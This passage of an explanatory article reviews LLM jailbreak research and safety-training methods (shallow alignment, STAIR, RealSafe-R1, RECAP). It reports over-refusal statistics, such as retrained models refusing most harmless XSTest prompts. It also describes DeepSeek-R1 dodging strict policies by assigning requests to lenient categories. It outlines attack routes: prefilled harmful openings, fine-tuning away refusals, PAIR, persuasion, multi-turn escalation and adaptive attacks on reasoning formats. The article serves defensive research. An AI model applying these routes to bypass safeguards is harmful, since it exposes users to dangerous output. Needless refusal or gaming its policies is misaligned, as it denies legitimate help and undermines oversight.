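The size of the improvement is less clear for Qwen2.5-7B because the paper gives two success rates for the undefended model with 32 examples, 39.5% and 22.0%. The researchers also relied on an automated judge, and they call for tests with more adaptive attackers. They did not test the search by Zheng and colleagues, which could look for examples that still work when a refusal follows.

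### Newer models

Even without SafeEnd, many-shot attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same study. But an attack that escalates gradually over several turns succeeded on GPT-4o for every AdvBench request.

Commercial services also make the few-example search harder to run. The search uses output probabilities to score examples, and Chen and colleagues treat these as unavailable for the commercial models they tested. Anil and colleagues note that consumer chat sites do not let users insert invented dialogue history, so even the basic many-shot attack needs developer access.

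In November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* reported a 0% success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol for prompts with 256 examples. OpenAI's safety filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so the result does not show whether the model itself would have refused them.

Broader automated attacks still succeed sometimes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of jailbreaks. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, a stricter rule than the single judge used in 2024. The models resisted most attempts, but the number of confirmed harmful answers ranged from 620 for Fable 5 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8.

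## STAIR: training a model to reason about risk before answering

The few-example search by Zheng and colleagues scored only the start of an answer, because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *STAIR*, a training method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, to address this weakness. A model trained with it writes out an analysis of the request and its risks before it answers or refuses. The paper's authors included Dong and Zhu, as well as researchers from RealAI, Beihang University, Alibaba and the AI company Baichuan.

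### Shallow alignment

STAIR addresses a weakness in safety training described by researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, which they call shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

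To see how much these openings matter, the researchers tested the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology normally goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore produce good results on most tests just by making the apology likely.

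Qi and colleagues then compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers. Their next-token probabilities differed a lot at the start of the answer and much less after that, so an attacker only has to get past the initial refusal. When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusal. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens.

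They trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In the later stage, where the model learns from ratings of its own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow. Their own remedy adds examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

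### Writing out the analysis first

Zhang and colleagues compare an immediate refusal to what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and instinctive. They want models to use something closer to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In one of their examples, a model with ordinary preference training refused a plain request for a program that posts hate speech automatically. It complied when the attacker presented the program as part of a game for a debate class and asked for an answer beginning with "Sure, I'm happy to help". The STAIR model listed the risks of automating provocative posts and then refused.

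Asking a model to reason is not enough to make it safer. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to think step by step, it resisted jailbreaks slightly less well, and its refusal rate on a set of requests involving stereotypes fell from 87% to 65%.

STAIR therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers took 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 ordinary ones and had GPT-4o respond to each with a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the final answer. Every chain begins with a step called "problem analysis", followed by other titled steps and then a separate block for the final answer. For requests found harmful during the reasoning, the final answer is a short refusal. After they removed badly formatted and unsafe examples, just under 20,000 remained.

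The format divides the reasoning into steps, which the next stage needs. The model also learns to begin every answer with a marker for a reasoning step, which conflicts with an attacker's instruction to begin with "Sure". Some of the gain in safety may come from this opening alone, and the paper has no experiment that separates its effect from that of the reasoning's content.

### Searching over reasoning steps

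In the second stage, the model produces its own training data. The aim is to find out which reasoning steps tend to lead to good final answers. The researchers use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The prompt is the root of the tree, each node below it is one reasoning step, and a path down from the root is a partial chain of thought. For each prompt, the search repeats these operations up to 200 times:

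1. Selection. The search moves down from the root, at each level taking the step with the highest value of $v_i + c\sqrt{\ln N_i / n_i}$. Here $v_i$ is the average reward of the answers reached through that step so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, and $N_i$ is the number of visits to the step before it. The square root is larger for rarely visited steps, so the search keeps trying them. The constant $c$, set to 1.5, controls how much weight this gets.
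2. Expansion. The model writes four alternative next steps.
3. Rollout. From one of these steps, the model continues until it reaches a final answer.
4. Backpropagation. The answer receives a reward, which updates the average of every step on the path.

The model itself produces the scores used to calculate the reward. It rates the final answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 in response to one prompt and labels the answer safe or unsafe in response to another. If the request has harmful intent, only a direct refusal counts as safe. The researchers rescale both ratings to between −1 and 1. They sometimes also apply a simple rule based on the answer's length and whether it contains the word "sorry".

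### One reward for helpfulness and safety

The search needs a single number, but adding the helpfulness rating $H$ to the safety rating $S$ would not work. A detailed answer to a harmful request might have $H = 1$ and $S = -1$, which gives the same sum, zero, as a plain refusal with $H = -1$ and $S = 1$.

Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for the reward $R(H, S)$:

- Every safe answer ($S > 0$) gets a higher reward than every unsafe one ($S < 0$).
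- Greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one, since useful instructions make a harmful answer worse.
- When safety stays fixed at some value $C_1$, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness. When helpfulness stays fixed at some value $C_2$, differences in reward equal differences in safety. The search then works like an ordinary one with a single goal.

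They also assume that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, so that $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$ for some function $F$. Integrating over $H$ gives

$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,H + G(S)$$

The third condition fixes most of what remains. With $S = C_1$, the reward must rise one for one with $H$, so $F(C_1) = 1$. With $H = C_2$, the expression $C_2F(S) + G(S)$ must equal $S$ plus a constant $c$, so $G(S) = S - C_2F(S) + c$. Putting this back gives

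$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,H + S - C_2F(S) + c$$

The second condition requires $F$ to be positive when $S$ is positive and negative when $S$ is negative. The simplest such function is $F(S) = S$, which makes $C_1 = 1$. The researchers then choose $C_2 = -1$ and $c = 0$:

$$R = S H + S + S = SH + 2S = S(H+2)$$

Because $H$ is never below −1, the factor $H + 2$ is always at least 1, so the reward has the same sign as $S$. Every safe answer gets a positive reward and every unsafe answer a negative one, so the first condition holds too. If $C_2$ were 0, the reward would be $S(H+1)$, and a safe refusal with $H = -1$ would get zero, the same as an unsafe answer with $H = -1$.

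The reward is $1 \times (-1+2) = 1$ for the plain refusal above and $-1 \times (1+2) = -3$ for the detailed harmful answer. The table adds two other cases.

| Answer | $H$ | $S$ | Simple sum $H+S$ | Reward $S(H+2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer to a harmless request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain refusal of a harmful request | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Useless answer to a harmful request | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
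| Detailed answer to a harmful request | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The proof covers final answers, but the search also compares reasoning steps, each valued by the average score of the answers it leads to. Averaging can rank a step that sometimes leads to harm above one that never does. Suppose that, for a borderline request, one step leads to three safe and fully helpful answers, each scoring 3, and one detailed harmful answer, scoring -3. Its average is $(3+3+3-3)/4 = 1.5$. Another step always leads to a plain refusal and averages 1, so it ranks lower.

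### Training on pairs of steps

Once a tree is complete, the researchers pair up alternative steps that follow the same earlier reasoning. They keep a pair only if the two values differ by enough and the better one is high enough. The model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred text more likely and rejected text less likely. For one pair, the loss is

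$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z^l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l \mid x, s)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the reasoning before both steps, $z^w$ is the better step and $z^l$ is the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives probabilities under a copy of the model from before the round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the model raises the better step's probability, relative to the old copy, by more than the worse step's.

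Preference training usually compares whole answers, so when one of two long answers is unsafe, the comparison doesn't show where its reasoning went wrong. Comparing two possible next steps that follow the same preceding text makes it possible to locate the error.

The researchers ran three rounds of search and training, each time building new trees with the latest model. Every round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. The second round added 1,000 jailbreak prompts and the third added 2,000. As in adversarial training on images, the current model helped generate its own training data, but the jailbreak prompts came from an existing collection rather than from new attacks on the model.

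### More search at answer time

The trees can also provide data for training a process reward model, which scores unfinished reasoning as well as complete answers. The researchers trained one on 70,000 pairs from the three rounds. It can guide the final STAIR model's answers in two ways. In best-of-N, STAIR writes N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, it writes several candidates for each step and continues only the highest-scoring.

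This is an example of test-time scaling, or using more computation on each answer to get a better one. Both kinds of search raised the main safety score by about 0.06 and the AlpacaEval score by more than three percentage points.

### Results

The researchers applied STAIR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. Their main safety test was StrongReject, in which GPT-4o grades whether a model complies with a harmful request and how useful its help is. They report a "goodness" score, which is one minus that grade, so 1 is the best possible result. Their main number averages this score over two jailbreak methods: PAIR, which rewrites the prompt, and PAP-Misrepresentation, which uses persuasion.

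The table gives the results for Llama. WildChat here means 219 highly toxic prompts from real conversations. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's in an automatic comparison, and it has known weaknesses. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject goodness | WildChat prompts refused | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
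| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 50.7% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO, a two-step form of DPO | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| Self-Rewarding, without reasoning steps | 0.46 | 49.8% | 26.4% | 88.1% |
| STAIR, reasoning format only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, round 1 | 0.70 | 58.0% | 34.5% | 86.8% |
| STAIR, round 2 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 36.2% | 87.3% |
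| STAIR, round 3 | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

STAIR raised Qwen's StrongReject goodness score from 0.38 to 0.85 and its AlpacaEval score from 20.1% to 26.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO made both models somewhat safer but cut their AlpacaEval scores sharply. The strongest evidence for STAIR is that it improved both measures on both models.

The gain in helpfulness is less certain than the gain in safety. Nearly six of the thirteen points Llama gained on AlpacaEval came from the first stage, when the model learned to imitate GPT-4o. No experiment in the paper separates the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of copying a stronger model. The paper also gives two AlpacaEval scores for the final Llama model, 38.7% in the main results and 36.0% in a later comparison. The lower score would make the gain about ten points.

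The final Llama model did well against two jailbreak methods, but it still failed to refuse about 30% of the WildChat prompts, which are toxic requests from real users.

With beam search, the final Llama model scored 0.94 on StrongReject. Zhang and colleagues compared it with commercial models of the time, of which Claude 3.5 also scored 0.94, Gemini 1.5 0.66, GPT-4o 0.38 and DeepSeek-R1 0.31. STAIR and Claude 3.5 were also close against PAIR, where they scored 0.90 and 0.91, and against the persuasion attack, where they scored 0.98 and 0.96. This was a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters, though it is limited evidence of overall safety. The researchers left out OpenAI's o1 because it kept returning warnings about jailbreak attempts.

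### Which parts of the method matter

The paper includes several ablations, experiments that change one part of a method and leave the rest alone. One tested the value of training on steps. Using the same search trees and the same number of training examples, the researchers compared three ways to train the model from the first stage:

- DPO on pairs of steps raised goodness from 0.65 to 0.70.
- DPO on pairs of complete answers raised it to 0.67.
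- Supervised fine-tuning on complete answers lowered it to 0.62.

Pairs of steps were therefore better, but by a modest amount.

Repeating the process mattered far more. The model scored 0.88 after three rounds, compared with 0.73 when the researchers built all the training data in a single round from the full set of prompts, and 0.67 when they trained three times as long on the first round's data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later rounds produce better data because a better model generates it.

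The exact reward formula made hardly any difference in a smaller experiment with 2,000 prompts and one round, where four rewards of the general form derived above scored between 0.66 and 0.68. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their three conditions. But all four rewards shared that form, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a simple sum of helpfulness and safety would have been.

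They also varied the share of safety data in the first stage. Increasing it still made the model safer and less helpful, but the model did better than the original Llama on both measures at every ratio they tried.

### A comparison with Deliberative Alignment

OpenAI had published a related method, Deliberative Alignment, alongside its o-series reasoning models. It trains a model to reason about written safety policies before deciding whether to answer. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a concurrent method that must start with a strong reasoning model. STAIR, by contrast, can start with an ordinary chat model.

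The researchers tried to reproduce it on two open 8-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Llama. They had OpenAI's o1-preview draft policies for seven kinds of harmful content, such as extremism and self-harm, then organised these by hand and added a general policy. They gave each model harmful prompts and the policies, and asked it to reason about whether to refuse. They then fine-tuned the models on the responses that ended in a refusal.

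| Model | Goodness, no jailbreak | Goodness, PAIR | Goodness, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenO1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| OpenO1 with Deliberative Alignment | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill with Deliberative Alignment | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| STAIR, round 3 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The reproduction made both models much better at refusing plain harmful requests but left them vulnerable to jailbreaks. It isn't a fair test of OpenAI's method because it used only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues list that omission as a possible reason for the result, along with the models' limited reasoning ability and the lack of more complex data.

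STAIR also started from a model with more safety training than the other two. The original Llama chat model already refused 88% of a set of plainly harmful requests, while OpenO1 refused 34% and the DeepSeek model 26%. The comparison still shows that training a small reasoning model to refuse based on the policies doesn't by itself protect it against jailbreaks.

### What the search costs

Training from scratch took 30 hours on eight A800 graphics processors, most of it spent generating data. Building one search tree took about 15 seconds. Because each tree yields many pairs, each pair took an average of 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for a method that samples and rates only complete answers.

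Without extra search, the final model is only moderately slower than the original. Average time per prompt rose from 0.25 to 0.31 seconds on StrongReject's harmful prompts and from 0.27 to 0.33 seconds on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests. Responses to the harmful prompts grew only slightly, from 303 to 320 tokens, while responses to the ordinary requests grew from 448 to 608.

Search at answer time takes much more computation. Choosing the best of eight answers took 1.07 seconds on StrongReject and 1.49 on AlpacaEval, roughly 3.5 to 4.5 times as long as generating a single STAIR answer. Beam search that keeps two candidates and generates four continuations of each produces about as many steps as best-of-eight. An operator who wants protection at the level of Claude 3.5 would therefore need the extra computation for every answer, including those to harmless requests.

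### Errors in the model's own ratings

STAIR avoids the cost of human ratings, but its reward formula turns mistakes about safety into large errors in the reward. If the model wrongly rates a detailed harmful answer as safe, $S$ is 1 instead of −1 and the reward is 3 instead of −3. The most useful harmful answers therefore get the largest undeserved rewards.

Each step's value averages over many answers, so random mistakes in the ratings partly cancel out, but systematic ones don't. A disguise that leads the model to treat a harmful request as harmless could also mislead it when it rates the answer, because the same model writes and rates the answers. Zhang and colleagues expect the ratings to be more reliable because the model reasons before giving them, but they report no comparison with ratings from people or a stronger model.

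The researchers did test self-scoring at answer time, using the model after round 1. Choosing the best of four answers by the model's own ratings raised the StrongReject goodness score from 0.70 to 0.74, the same score as with the process reward model. On AlpacaEval, self-scoring lowered the result from 32.9% to 32.0%, while the process reward model raised it slightly, to 33.1%. The model's ratings seem adequate for choosing among answers to harmful requests but too noisy for judging helpfulness. These results are indirect evidence about the training data, where a wrong rating can change what the model learns.

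The ratings also cover only the final answer. If the model includes dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer, the reward doesn't penalise those details.

### Jailbreak prompts in the training data

STAIR's training data includes 3,000 jailbreak prompts, so the model may have learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than to reason about risk. The researchers removed requests that overlapped with the tests, but they don't report whether the training prompts disguised requests in the same ways as PAIR and the persuasion attack.

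Exposure to jailbreak prompts cannot explain most of the improvement. The first stage and round 1 used none, yet by the end of round 1 Llama's goodness had already risen from 0.41 to 0.70, about three fifths of its total gain. For Qwen the share was about four fifths. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO used all 3,000 jailbreak prompts, with refusals as the correct answers, and reached only 0.47 and 0.51 on Llama. The prompts may explain some of the later gains, since after the first stage Llama improved most in the two rounds that used them. A run of all three rounds without jailbreak prompts would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't include one.

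### What the tests left out

The paper doesn't measure over-refusal directly. One of its benchmarks, XSTest, contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues used only the harmful requests. AlpacaEval would show whether a model refused many ordinary requests, but it is a poor test of how a model handles requests that only sound dangerous.

STAIR training may make models refuse some harmless questions. On a test of privacy judgement, Llama's score fell from 0.80 after round 1 to 0.74 after round 3, and Qwen's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute SACPO's very low score on the same test partly to such refusals, which may also explain these smaller falls. Outside tests disagree about how often STAIR models over-refuse. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports severe over-refusal, whereas *Beyond Surface-Level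 Detection* (2025) found that they refused only about 6% of benign tasks.

The experiments also don't show how much the written reasoning contributes to the decision. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the token-by-token comparison that had revealed shallow alignment. *ShallowDefend* made that comparison for a related design, in which a model writes an assessment and then a decision, and found that the effect of training was spread across the assessment. But in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four other reasoning models and could usually predict a refusal from a model's internal state before it had written any visible reasoning, which suggests that the decision may not depend much on that reasoning.

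The largest gap is that neither the paper nor its appendix describes an adaptive attack, one designed against STAIR. PAIR and the persuasion attack both predate STAIR, and the researchers don't report rerunning PAIR's rewriting process against the finished model. If they used ready-made prompts, the main scores measure resistance to transfer attacks.

The diagnosis suggests two possible adaptive attacks. Someone who controls the start of a model's answer could skip the analysis or supply one that finds no risk. Someone with only ordinary access could search for wording that leads the model to classify a harmful request as harmless. Tramèr and colleagues had broken three Tsinghua image defences with adaptive attacks, so researchers there had reason to expect more. In *ARMOR* (2025), other researchers later ran jailbreaks against several models, including STAIR, and optimised them separately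 for each one.

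## RealSafe-R1 and later tests of reasoning-based safety

STAIR taught ordinary chat models to reason about risk before answering. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, already reasoned at length before every answer but still complied with many harmful requests. In April 2025, *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) described a simple way to retrain the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. Yichi Zhang again led the work, and three of the six authors listed the company RealAI among their affiliations.

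### Noticing a risk and complying anyway

R1 was easy to jailbreak in DeepSeek's own tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9% when R1 ran without a separate risk-control filter.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1 often identified the risk in its reasoning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user asked how to hold a large event without alerting law enforcement. R1's reasoning mentioned possible illegal steps and the option of suggesting a lawyer, but its answer gave practical advice on keeping the event secret. The researchers concluded that R1 could recognise risks but had not learned how to respond to them.

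The researchers therefore had R1 write the training data. They gave it harmful requests and told it to look for risks while thinking, to refuse clearly if a risk was obvious, and otherwise to do what the user asked. They deleted every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 reasoned refusals of plain harmful requests and 5,000 of jailbreak prompts.

The instruction contained no detailed safety policies, although OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which inspired the project, relies on them. When the researchers gave R1 policies for different kinds of harm, it sometimes avoided the stricter ones by assigning a request to a more lenient category. They therefore used only requests that a model should clearly refuse, so that one general instruction was enough. This solved the problem but also removed the borderline cases that could have taught a model when not to refuse.

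Next they fine-tuned the five distilled R1 models, which have 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made such models by training smaller open models to imitate 800,000 samples curated with R1, without reinforcement learning. R1 also generated the new refusals, so they resembled what the smaller models already produced. Zhang and colleagues expected this similarity to protect the models' reasoning ability, which training on short refusals can damage.

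The training involved only one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 117 weight updates. It used no tree search or preference training.

### Results at five sizes

Each cell in the table gives the original distilled model's score, followed by RealSafe-R1's. The StrongReject scores measure harmful compliance from 0 to 1, so lower is better. The STAIR paper reported one minus this score. The other figures are percentages.

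| Model size | StrongReject, no jailbreak | StrongReject, PAIR | StrongReject, persuasion | Toxic WildChat prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.01 | 78.2 → 92.4 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.58 → 0.02 | 63.6 → 88.0 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
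| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 53.2 → 79.0 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 51.4 → 73.2 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.10 | 49.6 → 67.8 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

All five models became much harder to jailbreak. At 32B, the harmful score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR and from 0.61 to 0.10 under the persuasion attack. The 8B model did about as well as STAIR's final Llama model, scoring 0.75 against PAIR and 0.99 against persuasion on STAIR's scale, where the Llama model scored 0.79 and 0.97. Imitating 15,000 refusals gave roughly the same protection on these two tests as three rounds of search, although the two methods began with different models.

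The next table gives the scores on general tests, as percentages and again before and after the training.

| Model size | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86.3 → 86.4 | 31.0 → 25.3 | 33.7 → 33.3 | 12.1 → 10.2 | 26.8 → 29.9 |
| 7B | 93.7 → 94.9 | 62.2 → 59.1 | 47.9 → 49.3 | 34.3 → 30.7 | 38.5 → 45.8 |
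| 8B | 91.3 → 91.7 | 50.6 → 50.6 | 46.5 → 45.8 | 33.1 → 30.1 | 50.8 → 57.2 |
| 14B | 94.9 → 95.9 | 66.7 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 59.3 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 67.0 |
| 32B | 95.9 → 95.7 | 73.6 → 70.1 | 61.5 → 61.5 | 53.0 → 52.4 | 64.3 → 71.9 |

Mathematics performance was mostly stable, with MATH-500 scores moving by at most 1.2 points. AIME scores moved more, in both directions, but that test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth over three points. LiveCodeBench scores fell at all five model sizes, by the equivalent of one to six problems out of 166. Each drop is small, but all five are less likely to be noise than any one alone.

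Zhang and colleagues claim in the paper's title that the method works "without compromising reasoning capability". In support, they report that the average score on the five general tests rose at four of the five model sizes. But that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Without it, the average falls at four of the five sizes, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This loss is still small compared with the gain in safety, and it is close to that of *STAR-1* (2025), a concurrent method that uses only 1,000 examples and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1% to 3.0%.

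### Refusing harmless questions

The more serious drawback was over-refusal. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, which include figurative language, words with two meanings, and questions about historical events. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent assessment, had found that R1 and the other models it tested refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts.

After RealSafe-R1 training, full refusals of the 250 safe prompts rose from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7B model and from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32B model. Even the largest model declined to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?"

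Zhang and colleagues call this a "slight increase" in refusals of safe inputs. That description is hard to defend even for the 32B model, whose refusals nearly quadrupled, and is plainly wrong for the 7B model. Their example in the text is the 8B model, which fully answered 90.8% of safe prompts before training and 56.8% afterwards.

How much more often a model refuses unsafe prompts than safe ones indicates how well it tells them apart. In the 7B model, training reduced this gap from 27 percentage points to 9, so the model mostly learned to refuse more of everything. The gap also shrank in the 1.5B model. In the three larger models it grew from around 20 points to between 51 and 63, so they got better at distinguishing harmful requests, though they also refused too many safe ones.

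The training data can explain this pattern. All 15,000 examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, so a model could fit them with the same training loss by learning to refuse harmful requests or by learning to refuse anything that resembles one. Only harmless requests with real answers would have distinguished the two. The researchers told R1 to help when there was no clear risk, but they used only harmful prompts and deleted every answer that wasn't a refusal. The models probably kept solving mathematics problems because these look nothing like the harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues also suggest the lack of harmless data as a possible cause, and said they would address it in later work.

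Results from other researchers fit this explanation. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training a very small Qwen3 model only on refusals made it refuse 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts and lowered its reasoning scores. Model size also mattered in *R1-ACT* (2025), which used 1,000 training examples. After training, the distilled 1.5B model's compliance with harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 47.2%, while the trained 8B and 14B models complied with 88.0% and 84.4%.

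In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SafeChain, an earlier method that copies both R1's reasoning and its answers, was much less safe than RealSafe-R1 under the PAIR and persuasion attacks but much more willing to answer harmless questions. The 8B SafeChain model had harmful scores of 0.68 under PAIR and 0.50 under persuasion, and it refused just 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts.

### Outside tests of RealSafe-R1 and STAIR

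Zhang and colleagues released the RealSafe-R1 weights, so others could test them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of the model in *ReasoningGuard*. Their team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai, had developed a rival defence that inserts a safety reminder into a model's reasoning during generation.

At most 4% of RealSafe-R1's answers to 50 harmful requests received the worst harmfulness score, whether the requests were sent plainly or with any of three jailbreaks. A fourth jailbreak, which targets the way reasoning models think, succeeded far more often. The table shows that result and two others, again before and after the RealSafe-R1 training.

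| Test | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under the fourth jailbreak | 46% → 44% | 74% → 2% | 68% → 52% | 70% → 50% |
| Safe XSTest prompts fully refused | 2% → 40% | 0% → 24% | 0% → 22% | 0% → 8% |
| MATH-500 | 92.9% → 93.6% | 85.5% → 86.4% | 96.4% → 76.4% | 95.5% → 79.1% |

The 8B model, built on Llama, resisted this jailbreak almost completely, while the other three, built on Qwen, did not. PAIR also worked better on a second set of requests, where the 32B model complied with 61.4% of them, compared with 95.5% for the original.

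Over-refusal again fell as model size increased. The 7B model's rate was less than half the 88.8% reported in the original paper, but Wang and colleagues counted another 26% of answers as partial refusals and used only a sample of the prompts.

The drop in math scores at 14B and 32B contradicts the original paper, which reported almost no change. Wang and colleagues tested compressed models at these two sizes on a sample of problems. If they also compressed the original models, which still scored above 95%, compression alone can't explain the drop. Compression may hurt the retrained models more, but nobody has tested that.

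*Reasoned Safety Alignment*, by researchers at ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University, tests both of the Beijing group's methods. RealSafe-R1 refused 48.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. The Llama version of STAIR refused 36.0%, compared with 6.4% for the original Llama model. This is substantial over-refusal on this test, which the STAIR paper didn't measure.

The same study partly fills another gap by running PAIR against STAIR itself. STAIR's answers were safe 68.4% of the time when PAIR had built its prompts on GPT-4o-mini, but only 42.2% of the time when PAIR rewrote them in response to STAIR's own answers. A different judge model put the two figures at 91.1% and 87.9%, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the targeted attack was more successful by all three of the study's judges' ratings. PAIR doesn't exploit anything specific to STAIR, so an attack designed around STAIR's reasoning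 format might do better still.

The ByteDance researchers were also promoting their own method. Their models first draft a summary of the answer, then check it against safety policies and decide whether to answer. The idea is that a disguised request may hide harm that is visible in the answer. After imitation training, the Llama version gave safe answers to 69.7% of the PAIR prompts rewritten against it and refused 2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. After reinforcement learning, those figures were 96.8% and 0.8%.

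These models had the advantage of training on prompts that PAIR had built against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which the Llama version was trained. They also trained on far more harmless material than RealSafe-R1. More than half of the 80,000 examples for imitation training are harmless requests, and about 29,000 of those are written in the style of a jailbreak.

STAIR has become a regular point of comparison for newer methods, such as *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026).

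### Making the reasoning safe as well

STAIR's reward did not penalise harmful details in the reasoning if the answer was a refusal. Those details still matter because anyone running an open model can read the reasoning, and some commercial services display it. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, a follow-up to RealSafe-R1 by Yichi Zhang and colleagues, studies the safety of the reasoning itself and ways to correct it.

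*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that after training with STAR-1, the distilled 7B model still produced unsafe reasoning in 29.0% of cases and unsafe answers in 10.7%. A new preference method that treats reasoning and answers separately lowered these rates to 7.0% and 1.1%.

#### Training on flawed reasoning

Flawed reasoning can also make a model's answers less safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of one distilled R1 model's reasoning and made another model continue it. The 32B model gave safe answers to 72.2% of harmful requests on its own, but to only 35.1% when it continued the 1.5B model's reasoning. The 1.5B model's rate of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it started from the 32B model's reasoning.

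Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed reasoning. The researchers start the reasoning for some harmful requests with an unsafe passage from another model, and for some harmless requests with reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The model then writes the rest. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model has to abandon the flawed opening to score well. The weight updates use only the text the model wrote itself, so it doesn't learn to produce such openings.

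RECAP takes the remedy that Qi and colleagues had proposed for shallow alignment and applies it to reasoning. It adds the reverse case, recovery from needless refusal, which the RealSafe-R1 data lacked.

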